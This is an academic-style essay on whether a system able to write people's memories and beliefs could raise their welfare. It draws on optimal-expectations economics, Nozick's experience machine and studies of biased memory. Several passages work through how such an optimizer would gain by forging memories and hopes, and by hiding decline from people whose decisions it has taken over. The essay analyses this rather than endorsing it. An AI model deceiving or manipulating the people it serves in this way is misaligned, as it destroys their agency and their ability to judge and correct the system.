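The model is more restricted than the optimizer in two ways. The people in it remember only consumption that took place. They can also misjudge how likely something is, but they can't believe in something impossible. For example, a woman can be sure that she will win the lottery only if she has a ticket. An optimizer that writes memories could get around this second restriction by giving her a memory of buying one.

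Brunnermeier and Parker mention that people who remember good outcomes more easily will think them more likely in future. B. Douglas Bernheim and Raphael Thomadsen have a model in which people influence their own memories to enjoy the future more. This link between memory and expectation is a problem for the forgery in the five-stage example, where a bad past was useful because it made the present look good. Someone who remembers twenty years at 10 may expect to sink back there. An optimizer that could write only memories would have to weigh the person's relief at the present against their gloom about the future, but one that also wrote expectations could make them both relieved and hopeful.

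Brunnermeier and Parker think of the choice of beliefs in their model as an unconscious process, though in their slides for *Optimal Expectations* they suggest other readings, including one in which parents choose beliefs for their children. An optimizer would be in the position of those parents, but with far more control over what the person remembers.

### The effort of believing

Other economists think that holding false beliefs takes effort, apart from any bad decisions the beliefs lead to. *Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) describes a model by Andrew Caplin and John Leahy in which this effort depends on the Kullback–Leibler distance, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The person gives extra weight to good outcomes until the effort of believing in them outweighs the pleasure. If success gets four times the weight of failure, a 20 per cent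 chance of success feels like an even chance. A chance of zero stays at zero whatever the weight, so, as Leahy (2017) puts it, people can't wish impossible events into existence.

This seems to protect people even when their beliefs have no consequences. But Leahy adds that wishful thinking is strongest where the past is a poor guide to the future, such as in housing, stocks and retirement. Something is harder to believe when a person remembers evidence against it, so an optimizer that can edit memories can make it easier to believe. A man who has failed the same exam six times will find it hard to believe he is about to pass, but he will find it easy if the optimizer removes the six failures from his memory.

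### An expert who cares about feelings

Doctors face a version of the optimizer's choice, because what they say affects both their patients' decisions and their patients' hopes. *Emotional Agency* (Kőszegi, 2006) models a doctor who wants exactly what is best for her patient. The patient's utility is a weighted average of his future health and his present feelings about it, and those feelings depend on how healthy he expects to be. The doctor knows his prognosis but can't prove it. All she can usefully do is recommend aggressive treatment, which makes sense if the prognosis is good, or palliative care, which makes sense if it is bad.

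The doctor recommends aggressive treatment too often because the recommendation is itself good news, yet her patients are no more hopeful on average. Suppose ten patients have prognoses of 10, 20 and so on up to 100, and aggressive treatment is right for the top five. If the doctor recommends it only to them, they expect 80 on average and the others expect 30. Now suppose she also recommends it to the patients at 40 and 50, to give them hope. Once patients understand that she does this, those told to have aggressive treatment expect only 70, and those told to have palliative care expect 20. Both groups have less hope than before, and the average over all ten is still 55. If the unnecessary treatment lowers those two patients' prognoses by 5 each, average health and average hope both fall to 54.

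The more a patient's feelings matter, the more the doctor distorts her advice and the worse off the patient is on average. Kőszegi concludes that patients would do better if the doctor could commit to giving the medically right advice.

When the doctor can prove what she knows, the patient can also draw conclusions from her silence. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, ask how much a policy maker should tell a citizen whose beliefs affect his welfare. Kőszegi generalizes their result that an expert who is sure to have the information reveals all of it, because the listener would take silence for bad news. If the expert might know nothing, she can report good news and pretend ignorance when the news is bad. But if the listener has a decision to make, she may still reveal very bad news to prevent a serious mistake.

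These results are reassuring about ordinary doctors, because they suggest that patients who understand their doctor's motives can't be cheered up on average. Kőszegi leaves open what would happen with a naive patient. A patient whose beliefs an optimizer can write is the extreme case, because such a patient never has to interpret a recommendation, and so their average hope can rise far above their average health.

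### Why people's choices do not settle the matter

It may be hard to learn from people's choices what false beliefs are worth to them. Many economists think that a claim about someone's utility has to show up in choices, a principle called revealed preference. Ran Spiegler's *On Two Points of View Regarding Revealed Preference and Behavioral Economics* examines what the principle demands, including that economists be able to tell utility functions apart by the choices they lead to. Spiegler uses models in which beliefs carry utility as a test case, and considers the view that economists should keep the principle as a standard for judging such models. That standard is a problem for the optimal-beliefs approach, which explains behaviour by a pleasure that nobody can observe directly.

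*Persuading a Wishful Thinker* (2020) illustrates the difficulty with a person who shifts his beliefs towards pleasant outcomes and then acts on them. He behaves just like someone with accurate beliefs who minds risk less. If he buys a lottery ticket, nobody can tell from the purchase whether he enjoys the false hope or likes long shots. An optimizer has a reason to strengthen the hope only if he enjoys it.

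Caplin and Leahy say that standard revealed preference can't answer their own question, for a related reason. A patient can't show by choosing whether he would rather not know that he has a tumour, because a doctor who offers him that choice has already told him. Similarly, nobody can ask a woman whether she would like to forget her best twenty years without reminding her that she had them. Asking her afterwards whether she is happy with her past doesn't solve the problem, because she would answer from the memories the optimizer gave her.

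Spiegler's standard may be too strict for questions about welfare, since people do enjoy looking forward to things. But without evidence from choices, the size of the bonus in the five-stage example and the factor of 2 for the woman with the business are both guesses, and an optimizer needs such numbers to decide how much to deceive people.

### When the system makes the decisions

In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, beliefs stay near the truth mainly because acting on false ones leads to worse outcomes. The five-stage example has so far ignored this. A woman on the downhill life who remembers falling from 90 to 70 may respond by seeing a doctor or leaving a bad job. Suppose this stops the fall and she stays at 70. Her five stages add up to 370, she loses 10 for the fall she remembers, and her life scores 360. If the optimizer had instead given her memories of being at 10, she would have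 thought things were going wonderfully and changed nothing. She would have slid all the way down and scored 350, so the optimizer does better by leaving her memories alone.

Now suppose a capable system looks after her health and career and stops the fall whatever she believes. It makes the decisions for her, so her false beliefs no longer lead to bad ones. Her life still scores 360 with true memories, but it scores 530 with forged ones, because she stays at 70 and also enjoys a large imaginary rise at every stage.

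Brunnermeier and Parker don't discuss this case, but the inference follows from their model. They say that optimal beliefs are less accurate when errors have little effect on results, and that the model would need extra constraints to keep beliefs close to reality where acting on false beliefs does no harm. They also report that people in experiments give more optimistic probabilities when nothing depends on their answers. The example of the woman with the business shows how quickly the limit could weaken. If a system took over half of her decisions, and so halved the harm from her errors, her best belief would rise from 30 to 40 per cent. If it took over four-fifths, her best belief would be 70 per cent. Once only an eighth of the harm remained, her best belief would be that success was certain.

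Kőszegi's work suggests the objection that handing over decisions could make them worse. People can learn from what a system does on their behalf, so a woman whose system puts her on a strict treatment will realize that she is ill. Kőszegi considers an expert who acts herself instead of recommending an action, and finds that she still chooses the action that signals good news too often. The result can be worse than if she had known nothing and always taken the other action. His example is an army deciding whether to defend a city that is hard to hold. Its commanders may fight there because withdrawing would damage morale.

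But the commanders distort their decisions because people will see those decisions and draw conclusions from them. A system that can write beliefs directly can withdraw from the city instead of fighting for it, and have everyone remember a victory. Kőszegi's objection is much stronger against a system that can influence people only through what it says and does.

Other harms remain in either case. People who hand over their finances still vote, choose friends and advise their children, and false memories can mislead them in all of these. They also have to decide whether to keep the system, which is hard to do well with forged memories of how well it has served them. False beliefs do less harm as a person delegates more, but they are harmless only if nothing important depends on what the person thinks.

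Many people would also mind losing control of their lives, which ought to lower their momentary welfare. But this may not protect them, because they might not notice the loss. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI system which does what people intend can still reduce their real power over their future while leaving their feeling of control intact. On one theory they discuss, people feel "I did that" when the brain's prediction of an action's result matches what happens. A match is usually a good sign that the person caused the result, but it can occur when they didn't.

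Mitelut and colleagues base this partly on research in which people misjudged their own control over small actions. They extrapolate from that research to powerful AI systems and support the claim with simulations in simple environments, but they don't measure anyone's loss of control over a career or a life. Still, their point resembles the one about felt progress. If the woman at 70 misses being in charge, the optimizer can give her the feeling that she stopped the fall herself or never fell.

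Mitelut and colleagues propose that designers make preserving agency a separate goal from whatever else a system maximizes. If preserving agency means she must be able to find out that her life got worse and decide what to do about it, the optimizer can score only 360 instead of 530.

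## An experience machine that supplies the memory of a career

In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a device that gives people any experience they like. A customer floats in a tank with electrodes on her brain, and it seems to her that she is writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences from a large library, then comes out for a few minutes or hours to choose the next two. While she is in the tank, she doesn't know she is there. Nobody outside needs her help, because everyone else can plug in too.

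If nothing matters to people except how their lives feel, they should plug into the experience machine. Nozick thinks people wouldn't, and he gives three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years in a tank is brave or kind. They also want contact with a deeper reality than anything people can construct. He is most disturbed that such machines live our lives for us.

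In 1989 Nozick described the machine again, this time as a choice for the rest of one's life that people forget having made. He also argued that most people would give up some happiness for a life that gets happier rather than less happy. The machine could satisfy that preference too, since a customer can order experiences that get a little better every year. Anyone who still thinks the customer's life lacks something must therefore be objecting to something other than its direction.

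These customers live through everything they remember from the tank. An optimizer that writes memories can skip the experiences and supply only the memory of a career, as the machine did for the second Anna. Comparing her case with other ways of supplying a career helps show what her life lacks.

### Five ways to supply a career

Suppose Anna has one of five histories, and in each she wakes up this morning proud of her ten years at the violin.

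In the *simulated career*, she spent the ten years in the tank. She experienced every lesson, and experienced choosing and trying, but the machine followed a script that her choices couldn't change. In the *implanted memory*, she spent the ten years working in a bank, and last night a machine replaced her memories of the bank with memories of the violin. The *installed skill* is the same, except that the machine also gave her the ability to play. In the *restored memory*, she really learned the violin, but the machine replaced her memories of learning it with an accurate copy. In the *virtual struggle*, she spent the ten years in a virtual world that responded to what she did, and she learned to play a virtual violin that was as hard to play as a wooden one.

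| | Can she play now? | Did the years of learning happen? | Did she bring her playing about? | Does her memory come from those years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated career | Only if the machine adds the skill | No, only the experience of them | No | No, from the simulation |
| Implanted memory | No | No | No | No |
| Installed skill | Yes | No | No | No |
| Restored memory | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through the copy, if at all |
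| Virtual struggle | Yes, in the virtual world | Yes, in the virtual world | Yes | Yes |

A scripted simulation might teach Anna something about music, but her fingers have had no practice. Whether the restored memory comes from her lessons depends on where the machine got its copy. If it read Anna's own memories before erasing them, the copy still comes from the lessons, as a backup comes from the original file. If it wrote the story for another customer and the story happens to fit Anna exactly, the lessons played no part in producing the memory.

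Even an optimizer that measures present abilities as well as experiences can't distinguish the Anna with the installed skill from the Anna with the restored memory, because they differ only in what happened before today.

Anna loses the least when the machine restores the memory of a career she actually had. She would probably still be upset to learn that a machine had rewritten her memory, even accurately. Nozick can explain why, because he thinks people value a connection with reality and not just true beliefs. If the memory matches her life only by luck, she would believe the same story even if she had spent those ten years at the bank. Still, she did the work and she can play the Bach. Someone who forgot a career after an accident would have no reason to disown it when her family told her about it. So the value of those ten years can't depend mainly on how Anna comes to remember them.

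An installed skill gives a person the ability without the history of acquiring it. Nozick imagines something similar, a transformation machine that turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be. He thinks nobody would use it and then plug into the experience machine, so something must matter besides experiences and what one is like. He adds a result machine, which produces in the world whatever results a person would have produced. Suppose Anna gets all of this overnight. She can play, her recordings are in the shops and people love them, and she remembers making them in a cold church in February.

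This is a much better offer than the tank, and it might tempt someone who would never get into one. She lives in the ordinary world and her friends are real. She is a definite sort of person, and she is in contact with reality except about her own past. Of the three reasons for refusing the tank, only the wish to do things clearly applies, because she made none of the recordings.

The simulated career includes ten years of experiences, while the implanted memory supplies only the recollection of them. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, compares two ways a machine could simulate reading an interesting book. It could give someone every word, along with the surprise and curiosity of reading it, or only a dreamlike impression of turning the pages and thinking how interesting they were. Kraut thinks that someone who takes in the words loses very little by being in a tank, while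 someone with only the impression gets nothing of value from the book. The Anna with the implanted memory is like the person with the impression, since she never had the experiences she remembers.

Adding up momentary welfare can still favour the implanted memory over the simulated career, just as it favoured giving the artist Frances comfortable early years and forged memories of poverty. Ten pleasant years at the bank contain more total welfare than ten years of scripted boredom and frustration, and the machine needs only one night to implant the memory.

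### Being in a simulation and being wrong about one's life

The virtual struggle and the simulated career both take place in a tank, but most people would probably much prefer the struggle. In the virtual struggle, a wrong note sounds wrong, and Anna gets better because she practises. If she also knows that her world is virtual and that her teacher is a real person in another tank, she isn't mistaken about her career. When she says that she passed an audition, she is right, because she means the virtual one.

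Now suppose the machine corrects her intonation before she hears it, fills the jury with figures that have no minds, and makes them applaud. She plays badly even by the standards of the virtual world, and she doesn't know it. She would be in much the same position without any machine if a rich uncle had paid her teachers, the jury and the audience to pretend. Nozick gives a similar example, in which people take pride in their art while the critics who praise it snicker behind their backs. He points out that we wouldn't want such a life for our children, however happy it felt.

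Being in a simulation and being wrong about one's career are separate complaints, because either can occur without the other. Being wrong seems much more serious. *Against Brain-in-a-Vatism* (Cogburn and Silcox, 2013) argues that philosophers who see virtual reality as a serious threat to human well-being, often because of the experience machine, have fundamentally misunderstood virtual reality. The case of the virtual struggle supports this view, at least if Anna knows she is in a simulation and has company.

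Nozick's objection that the machine offers only a man-made reality is weak against the virtual struggle. Chess is man-made too, and people have careers in it. If Anna had spent her ten years in the tank on mathematics and proved a theorem, the theorem would be just as true outside. Nozick allows that the machine might be less objectionable if everyone shared the same illusion, but he would still object, because sharing an illusion doesn't make it true. That is a fair reply to a shared illusion, but the virtual struggle needn't involve one.

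The Anna with the implanted memory has the opposite problem. She is right about almost everything she will see today and isn't in a simulation, so a defence of virtual reality doesn't help her.

### Effort, skill and luck

Gwen Bradford's account of achievement helps explain what the virtual struggle has and the installed skill lacks. In her view, an achievement consists of a process that leads to a result. The process must be difficult and must cause the result competently, meaning roughly that the person understands what she is doing well enough for the result not to be a fluke. An ordinary career meets both conditions. So does the case of restored memory, because neither condition depends on what the person remembers afterwards. The virtual struggle also meets them, since it is hard and Anna learns by practising. The installed skill has a result but no process, and the simulated career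 has the feeling of a difficult process but no result.

Simon Keller thinks that achieving a goal makes a person's life go better in one respect, even if the goal is foolish. But the Anna who worked in the bank never set out to learn the violin. The machine fabricated the goal along with the success, so she had nothing to achieve. How good the virtual struggle is also depends on her goal. If Anna wanted to master the virtual violin, she has done so. If she got into the tank hoping to play in a concert hall, she may pick up a wooden violin and find that she still has years of work ahead.

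Even when the effort and the success are both real, it matters whether one led to the other. Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* illustrates this with a politician who toils for years and then either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires young. The election is a reward he earned and makes his struggles a good investment, while the lottery win is a windfall that makes them superfluous. Velleman concludes that the two events could contribute differently to the value of his life even if they raised his momentary welfare equally.

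A machine could do the same thing to Anna. Suppose that she practises for ten years and makes no progress. One night the machine installs the skill without changing her memories. She wakes up able to play and assumes that the practice has finally worked. Her ability is real, and her memories of the lessons are accurate and come from those ten years, but she is wrong about why she can play.

It isn't obvious that this life is better than the one with the installed skill. Her effort was real, but it was wasted, and the other Anna at least had ten pleasant years at the bank. In neither life did her effort lead to the result, which is what made the politician's election worth more than his lottery win. Effort can also be responsible for only part of a result. If practice took Anna halfway and the machine did the rest, she deserves some of the credit, as a pupil does when a good teacher did much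 of the work.

The politician's desire to win may not fully explain why the election is better. Velleman tests a similar explanation with his example of a troubled marriage that later becomes happy. He supposes that for the ten bad years you wanted equally to be happy with your first partner and to start again with someone else, but only ever acted on the first desire. Whether the marriage recovers or you leave and remarry happily, one desire is satisfied and the other isn't. Velleman is still inclined to prefer the recovery, because you struggled for it. This matters if the optimizer can write desires. It could give Anna a lifelong wish to play and satisfy it the same night, but it couldn't make it true that she had worked for it.

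Velleman argues that if a life's value were just a sum, a lesson from a book would make up for a tragedy just as much as an equally valuable lesson from the tragedy itself. He thinks people want to learn from the tragedy itself because that gives it a useful place in their lives. Suppose a failed audition taught Anna to prepare properly. A machine could instead have installed the same lesson while she slept, along with the belief that she had learned it from the failure. She would be equally well prepared for the next audition, but the failure would have done her no good.

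### Whether a sense of accomplishment is enough

Kraut wouldn't accept that these differences affect Anna's welfare. He holds that everything good for a person is an experience, and that pleasure is only one of many good experiences. On his view, a sense of accomplishment makes a life go well, not accomplishment itself. In an example similar to Anna's case, a man in the machine seems to be sitting in a small hall with perfect acoustics, listening to a musician play Bach's sonatas for unaccompanied violin. There is no actual sound, but Kraut finds it implausible that the man's enjoyment is worth less than that of a listener in a real hall.

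This argument is convincing about listening, but less so about playing. The machine lets the man hear the music, which is what he wants, but Anna wants to play it, and the simulated career gives her only the experience of playing. Kraut also compares life in the machine to a life devoted to novels, which would not be worse just because Madame Bovary never existed. But novel readers usually know they are reading fiction. Someone who believed that *Madame Bovary* was a letter from her sister would be much worse off, even if she was equally absorbed in it.

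Kraut has a better argument about a three-year-old who chooses two years of tasting chocolate cake in the machine, then another two, and so on. Her choice is bad because her experience is too narrow, not because it is an illusion. Years of tasting real cake and nothing else would be just as bad. People may dislike the machine partly because they imagine that it offers only simple pleasures like this one.

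Kraut says that memories and expectations colour present experience, and that difficulties can deepen a life if they form part of a larger whole. Anna's fabricated memories of a career colour her breakfast and make it part of a larger whole that includes past difficulties, so they aren't narrow. Kraut can say that she missed ten years of rich experience playing the violin, but he can't find anything wrong with her experience that morning.

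Theunissen points out that if only experience matters, as Kraut holds, then whether anyone reads the work on which you spent your best years makes no difference to the quality of your life. Kraut's fallback position is that even if some goods aren't experiences, they might be so minor that no amount of them could outweigh enough good experience. An optimizer that ignored them would then rarely go wrong. But Kraut ranks goods by appealing to what people have learned from experiencing them. Although this may work for comparing music with chocolate cake, it can't show how much real accomplishment matters beyond the sense of accomplishment, because the two feel the same.

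Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, defends the narrower view that only enjoyment is good for people. He starts with a case that challenges it. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is brave and kind, and enjoys all of it. Q has been in an experience machine since birth, and the machine replays P's experiences to her. A hedonist has to say that P and Q are equally well off. Crisp admits that most people will recoil from this, but he aims to show that hedonism can still be a reasonable view.

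One of his replies is that people who pursue accomplishment for its own sake usually enjoy both the pursuit and the results. A hedonist can therefore recommend valuing accomplishment as an effective way to be happy, just as someone who cares only about good consequences can recommend a firm rule against lying. This explains well why people care about accomplishment, but it applies only to people who have no quicker way to get that enjoyment. An optimizer that can write memories has a quicker way, so the explanation gives it no reason to leave Anna with her teacher.

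Crisp also suggests that people may value accomplishment because early hunters who achieved more received more esteem and a larger share of the food. He concedes that pleasure has an evolutionary history too, but thinks its value depends less on other people's attitudes. This explanation gives some reason to doubt the value of accomplishment, but not a strong one, because people can come to value something for status and later find other reasons to value it.

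He then asks how important accomplishments would look from a wider perspective. Writing *War and Peace* is nothing compared with creating a universe, and if everyone were about as clever as Einstein, physics at his level might not seem so valuable. These comparisons make great achievements look smaller, but they don't affect Anna's case. Thousands of other people can play Bach, and her case depends on whether she learned to do so through her own work.

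Crisp also raises free will. If people's choices are determined, it isn't clear why Q should be any less autonomous than P. Even then, the virtual struggle and the simulated career would differ. Anna improves in the virtual struggle because she practises, even if she was always going to practise, whereas the script of the simulated career would have given her the same experience of improving whatever she chose.

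Crisp's last example is R, who has P's accomplishments without any of the enjoyment or suffering. Crisp plausibly doubts that such a life has any value for R. But this shows only that accomplishment isn't worth much to a person who gets no enjoyment from it, not that enjoyment is worth as much without accomplishment as with it. When he discusses the appreciation of art, Crisp argues that if appreciation could add value alongside enjoyment, it should also be able to add value alone. But something can add value in combination without being valuable alone, as salt can improve soup without being good by itself.

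Critics have another argument against giving reality any role in welfare. Reality might matter because people want to contribute to it, or because they want their experience of it to be accurate. These critics say both views imply differences in welfare where there are none. For example, two people might look at the night sky with equal wonder, one at a star that still exists and the other at a star that burned out long ago. It would be strange to say that the second person was worse off.

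One could answer that errors matter only when they concern something a person has worked for. The stargazer has put no effort into the star's survival. But if an astronomer spent thirty years studying a planet that was really a flaw in the telescope, many people would feel sorry for her even if she never found out. This answer also covers Anna's ten years, but it leaves some hard cases. If two people plant trees and move away, and a storm later destroys one of the trees, it isn't clear that either person is worse off.

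### What people say about the machine

Philosophers often treat the experience machine as a refutation of hedonism, but they don't always mean the same argument. Feldman's *What we learn from the experience machine* (2011) suggests that Nozick's passage may be a kind of Rorschach test, because different readers find different arguments in it. Hawkins's *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (2016) sets out a simple version: if only experiences mattered to welfare, most people would want to plug in, but most people don't, so other things must matter.

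The argument fails if people refuse for reasons unrelated to their own welfare. Hawkins herself wouldn't plug in, because she would never find out what happened to the people she loves. She thinks she would want to know this even if knowing wasn't good for her. With an implanted memory, Anna can still follow the lives of her family. But she might want to know about her own past even if knowing wasn't good for her, so her refusal of the implant wouldn't prove that it was bad for her either.

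The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes several experiments on whether most people would refuse to plug in. Dan Weijers (2014) gave questionnaires to marketing and philosophy students, with about 80 people answering each version. When he used Nozick's 1974 description, 84 per cent refused. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) used a shorter description, and 71 per cent refused.

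Some of these refusals aren't good evidence that reality matters. Of the students who refused in Weijers's experiment, 34 per cent rejected part of the description, for example because they worried that the machine would break down. Another 9 per cent thought that coming out every two years would be depressing. Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help much. Guido Löhr (2018) found that 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the example in some way, compared with 39 per cent of other people.

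Felipe De Brigard (2010) reversed the choice by asking a small number of philosophy students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. If people's answers depended only on how much they valued reality and pleasure, it shouldn't matter where they started. In one version, real life meant being held in a maximum-security prison in West Virginia, and only 13 per cent chose to leave the machine. Someone can value reality very highly and still not want to go to prison, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the figure without mentioning the prison. In other versions, the students split roughly evenly.

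An even split is still far below 84 per cent. De Brigard attributes the difference to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are. This is probably part of the explanation, but it can't explain why around half of the students would leave a machine they had always lived in, since the bias would favour staying. Those who chose to stay may not have been biased at all. They may have assumed that real life would be worse, or not wanted to abandon the people they knew.

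Weijers tried to reduce status quo bias by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent half her life in a machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there. In this version, 55 per cent chose the machine. But the new version also changed whose life participants were judging, where that person had been living, and where she had been happiest. Any of these changes could have affected the answers, so the result doesn't show how much of the original 84 per cent came from status quo bias.

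Hawkins thinks De Brigard's results don't tell us whether experience is all that matters to welfare. Together, the experiments weaken Nozick's original argument, because they show that refusals depend heavily on how the choice is described. But they don't support hedonism either, since a preference for staying put is no more reliable a guide to value for someone inside the machine than for someone outside it.

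### What the experiments leave untested

All these experiments concern experiences that people would have in the future or are already having. None covers a past that a person remembers but never lived through, even in simulation. The high rates of refusal may not apply to such memories, because much of what puts people off the machine is the tank and the separation from everyone else.

Another result from Hindriks and Douven may be a better guide. When they replaced the machine with a pill, the proportion who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the pill changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world. An implanted memory falls between the machine and the pill. Anna perceives the world correctly from breakfast on, but she has a false belief about her past as well as a feeling that doesn't fit the facts. More people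 might therefore accept an implant than the machine.

They might also be more reluctant because the implant alters the person directly. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw argues that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust would find it odd, so the machine would have to change much of her psychology to convince her. He doubts that she would still be the same person. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that readers should assume she survives, as part of the example. That is reasonable for Nozick's purposes, but implanting a career consists entirely of changing a person's memories. If erasing Anna's ten years at the bank also erases friendships and habits she formed there, someone deciding whether to accept the implant has good reason to ask how much of the original person will be left to enjoy the violin.

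A survey could test the comparison more directly by describing two strangers who play equally well and are equally proud of having practised for ten years, though only one of them did. Richard Rowland (2017) used a similar design for the experience machine. He asked people which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, and more than 90 per cent chose the life in contact with reality. But he didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good. Also, because choosing reality meant giving up no pleasure, even someone almost sure that only pleasure matters had a reason to choose it, in case contact with reality matters too.

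A better survey would therefore allow a tie. It would also give the stranger who never practised some extra happiness, say one or five more good years, to measure how much happiness people would give up for the real career. It could also include the Anna whose practice failed and the Anna with the accurate copy. If people minded the failed practice much more than the copied memory, that would suggest they care more about effort leading to results than about where memories come from.

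Reversing the choice, as De Brigard did, would be especially important here. Participants could imagine learning that a machine had fabricated their memories of their careers a year ago and could now restore their true memories. The fabricated career would be the status quo, so status quo bias would favour keeping it.

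## A study course that did not work but was remembered as working

In the five-stage example, an optimizer raised its score by giving people memories of a worse past than their real one. Some students have given themselves such memories. Conway and Ross (1984), in *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, studied undergraduates who wanted to take a study skills course. All of them first rated their own skills. Some then took the course while others stayed on a waiting list, and when the course ended, both groups tried to recall their original ratings.

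The students who had taken the course remembered rating themselves lower than they had. The waiting-list students' errors were not consistently too high or too low. Those who took the course also reported more improvement and expected better grades, but their grades were no better than anyone else's. When the psychologists later asked about that term's grades, the students who had taken the course remembered them as higher than they were, while the waiting-list students again showed no such bias.

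Conway and Ross attribute this to the students' assumptions about courses. Hardly anyone can see a skill like note-taking improve from week to week, so people infer how much it must have improved. A student who believes that study courses help, and who thinks her skills are now about average, can infer that they used to be poor. Suppose she rated her skills 5 out of 10 before the course and they are still at 5. If she remembers rating them 3, she feels that she has gained 2 points.

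The mistake about grades matters for the model with false hopes, in which disappointment cancelled much of the benefit unless the optimizer also erased the memory of having hoped for more. These students didn't get the better grades they wanted, but in time they remembered getting grades closer to what they had hoped for. The university had the real grades on file throughout, but the students had no reason to look at them.

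Grades may be a crude measure, and the students' skills may have improved in ways their exams missed. But that wouldn't explain the errors of memory, because Conway and Ross could compare what the students recalled with their original ratings.

The students did attend the course, so they are more like the Anna whose ten years of practice brought no improvement than like the second Anna. Their effort was real, and so were most of their memories of it, but they wrongly believed that it had helped.

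### Changing one's mind about the past

People who rate their old selves lower after a course are sometimes right. A man may think he is a good listener until a course on interviewing shows him how often he interrupts. His first rating was too high, and the lower one he gives in hindsight may be fairer. For this reason, researchers who evaluate training sometimes use a "thentest", a questionnaire in which people who have finished a programme rate how good they were before it.

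Conway and Ross avoided this difficulty by asking students to recall their first ratings rather than reassess how good they had been. A student who had learned that her first rating was too generous could still have reported it correctly.

Evaluators who use only one of the two questionnaires have a harder problem, because either one can be wrong. Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011) explain that people who look back may exaggerate a programme's effect to justify their effort, because they assume it worked, or because they want to seem improved. Before a programme, people may not know the skill well enough to judge their own ability, and some understate it in order to get a place. An optimizer that measured progress by asking people about it would therefore have no unbiased baseline, even if it asked both before and after.

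Hindsight can also make people's earlier selves look better, even when they believe a course has helped them. *Quality Assessment and Modulating Factors on Self-Regulatory Behavior in Peer-Assisted Medical Learning* reports on 335 people who rated their competence in 35 areas before and after taking technical courses. Afterwards, they also rated how competent they had been at the start. These retrospective ratings differed significantly from the original ones in 23 areas and were higher in 22 of them. The participants had apparently been too modest before the course, or came to think so. They still saw improvement in all 35 areas, but in those 22 they saw less than their original ratings implied.

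People can be just as likely to believe that training helped them whatever the training consists of. In *Cognitive training with casual video games*, two groups played games that exercise working memory and reasoning, and an active control group played other games. In the first two groups, 33 and 44 per cent said the study had improved how they went about their daily activities, compared with 37 per cent of the control group and 12.5 per cent of people who had no training. All three groups may have benefited from playing, so these answers don't prove that anyone was wrong. But people who credited the reasoning games in particular had little basis for it, since players of the other games reported improvement about as often.

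### The habit of thinking less of an earlier self

People can feel they have improved without taking a course. Wilson and Ross (2001) argue in *From chump to champ* that people protect a favourable view of themselves by criticizing their distant past selves and praising their recent ones. A woman who thinks she was selfish at twenty can feel kind at thirty without having become any kinder. In two of their studies, people were more critical of their distant past selves than of their current ones. A third study found this pattern even when ratings people had made at the time showed no improvement.

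Wilson and Ross expect the effect to be stronger for attributes that matter more to a person, and stronger for the self than for other people. If they are right, people's comparisons of their past and present selves are least reliable where improvement would count most towards a good life. The effect also depends on how distant the past seems. People tend to praise a past self that feels recent, because it reflects on who they are now, and to criticize one that feels remote, because that makes the present self look better. A system built to make people feel they have progressed might therefore not have to change any memory, since it could try to make the same year feel longer ago.

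*A Cognitive–Ecological Approach to Temporal Self-Appraisals*, by Baldwin, Alves and Unkelbach (2024), explains how people compare themselves with their past selves without starting from the wish to feel good. It assumes that people have more good attributes than bad ones, but that the bad ones are more varied. Punctual people, for example, are all punctual in much the same way, but there are many ways to be unreliable. The attributes someone shares with her past self will therefore tend to be better than the ones that differ. On this model, a person who looks for differences will find faults. If so, simply asking people how they have changed could affect whether they think they have improved.

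The evidence that people see their past selves as worse is mixed. *Change Over Time* tried to replicate Wilson and Ross's findings over three and a half months by asking participants to rate themselves, acquaintances and people close to them. Participants rated each person the same in the past as in the present, however distant the past felt. One null result over a fairly short period doesn't refute the original studies, but it suggests that people don't automatically see their past selves as worse. *Cultural Discrepancies in Self-Appraisals* adds that Wilson and Ross's participants were Western. People who grow up with a different attitude to self-praise may have less reason to view their past selves unflatteringly.

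People can also misremember their own record much sooner. *I would not have done that*, by Sawa, Cremer and colleagues, reports three experiments with a total of 500 people, who made guesses in games and later tried to remember them. Players selectively forgot their unsuccessful guesses within minutes, without noticing. When they reconstructed a decision, they mixed what they remembered choosing with what they believed they would have chosen.

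Forgetting bad guesses is like the students' error about their grades, because in both cases a person remembers a better record than she had. It differs from remembering an early rating as too low, because it makes the past look better and so could even reduce how much improvement she sees. Someone who has forgotten half her mistakes also has a reason, given what she remembers, to think her next guess will be right.

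### Loyalty cards with a head start

Companies can make people feel progress toward a goal as well as about their past, and two experiments with loyalty cards show how little this requires. Nunes and Drèze (2006), in *The Endowed Progress Effect*, gave 300 customers of a car wash a card that earned a free wash. Half of the cards required eight stamps, and the other half required ten but came with two already stamped, so everyone had to buy eight washes. Thirty-four per cent of the customers with the head start completed the card, compared with 19 per cent of the others.

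In a similar study at a university café, Kivetz, Urminsky and Zheng (2006) gave 108 customers either a card with ten empty spaces or one with twelve spaces and two bonus stamps. Both groups had to buy ten coffees to fill the card. Customers with the empty card took 15.6 days on average, while those with the bonus stamps took 12.7.

The explanation is an idea from the behaviourist Clark Hull, who found in the 1930s that rats in a straight runway ran faster as they got closer to the food. Kivetz and colleagues apply it to people, with distance as a proportion of the whole:

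*felt distance = (stamps required − stamps already on the card) ÷ stamps required*

The empty card starts at 10 ÷ 10, or 1. The card with the bonus starts at 10 ÷ 12, or 0.83, so its owner feels closer to the free coffee even though both cards need 10 more purchases. By this formula, a card with 100 spaces and 90 free stamps would start at 0.1. Kivetz and colleagues doubt that the formula holds in such an extreme case, and expect people to think in proportions only within a reasonable range.

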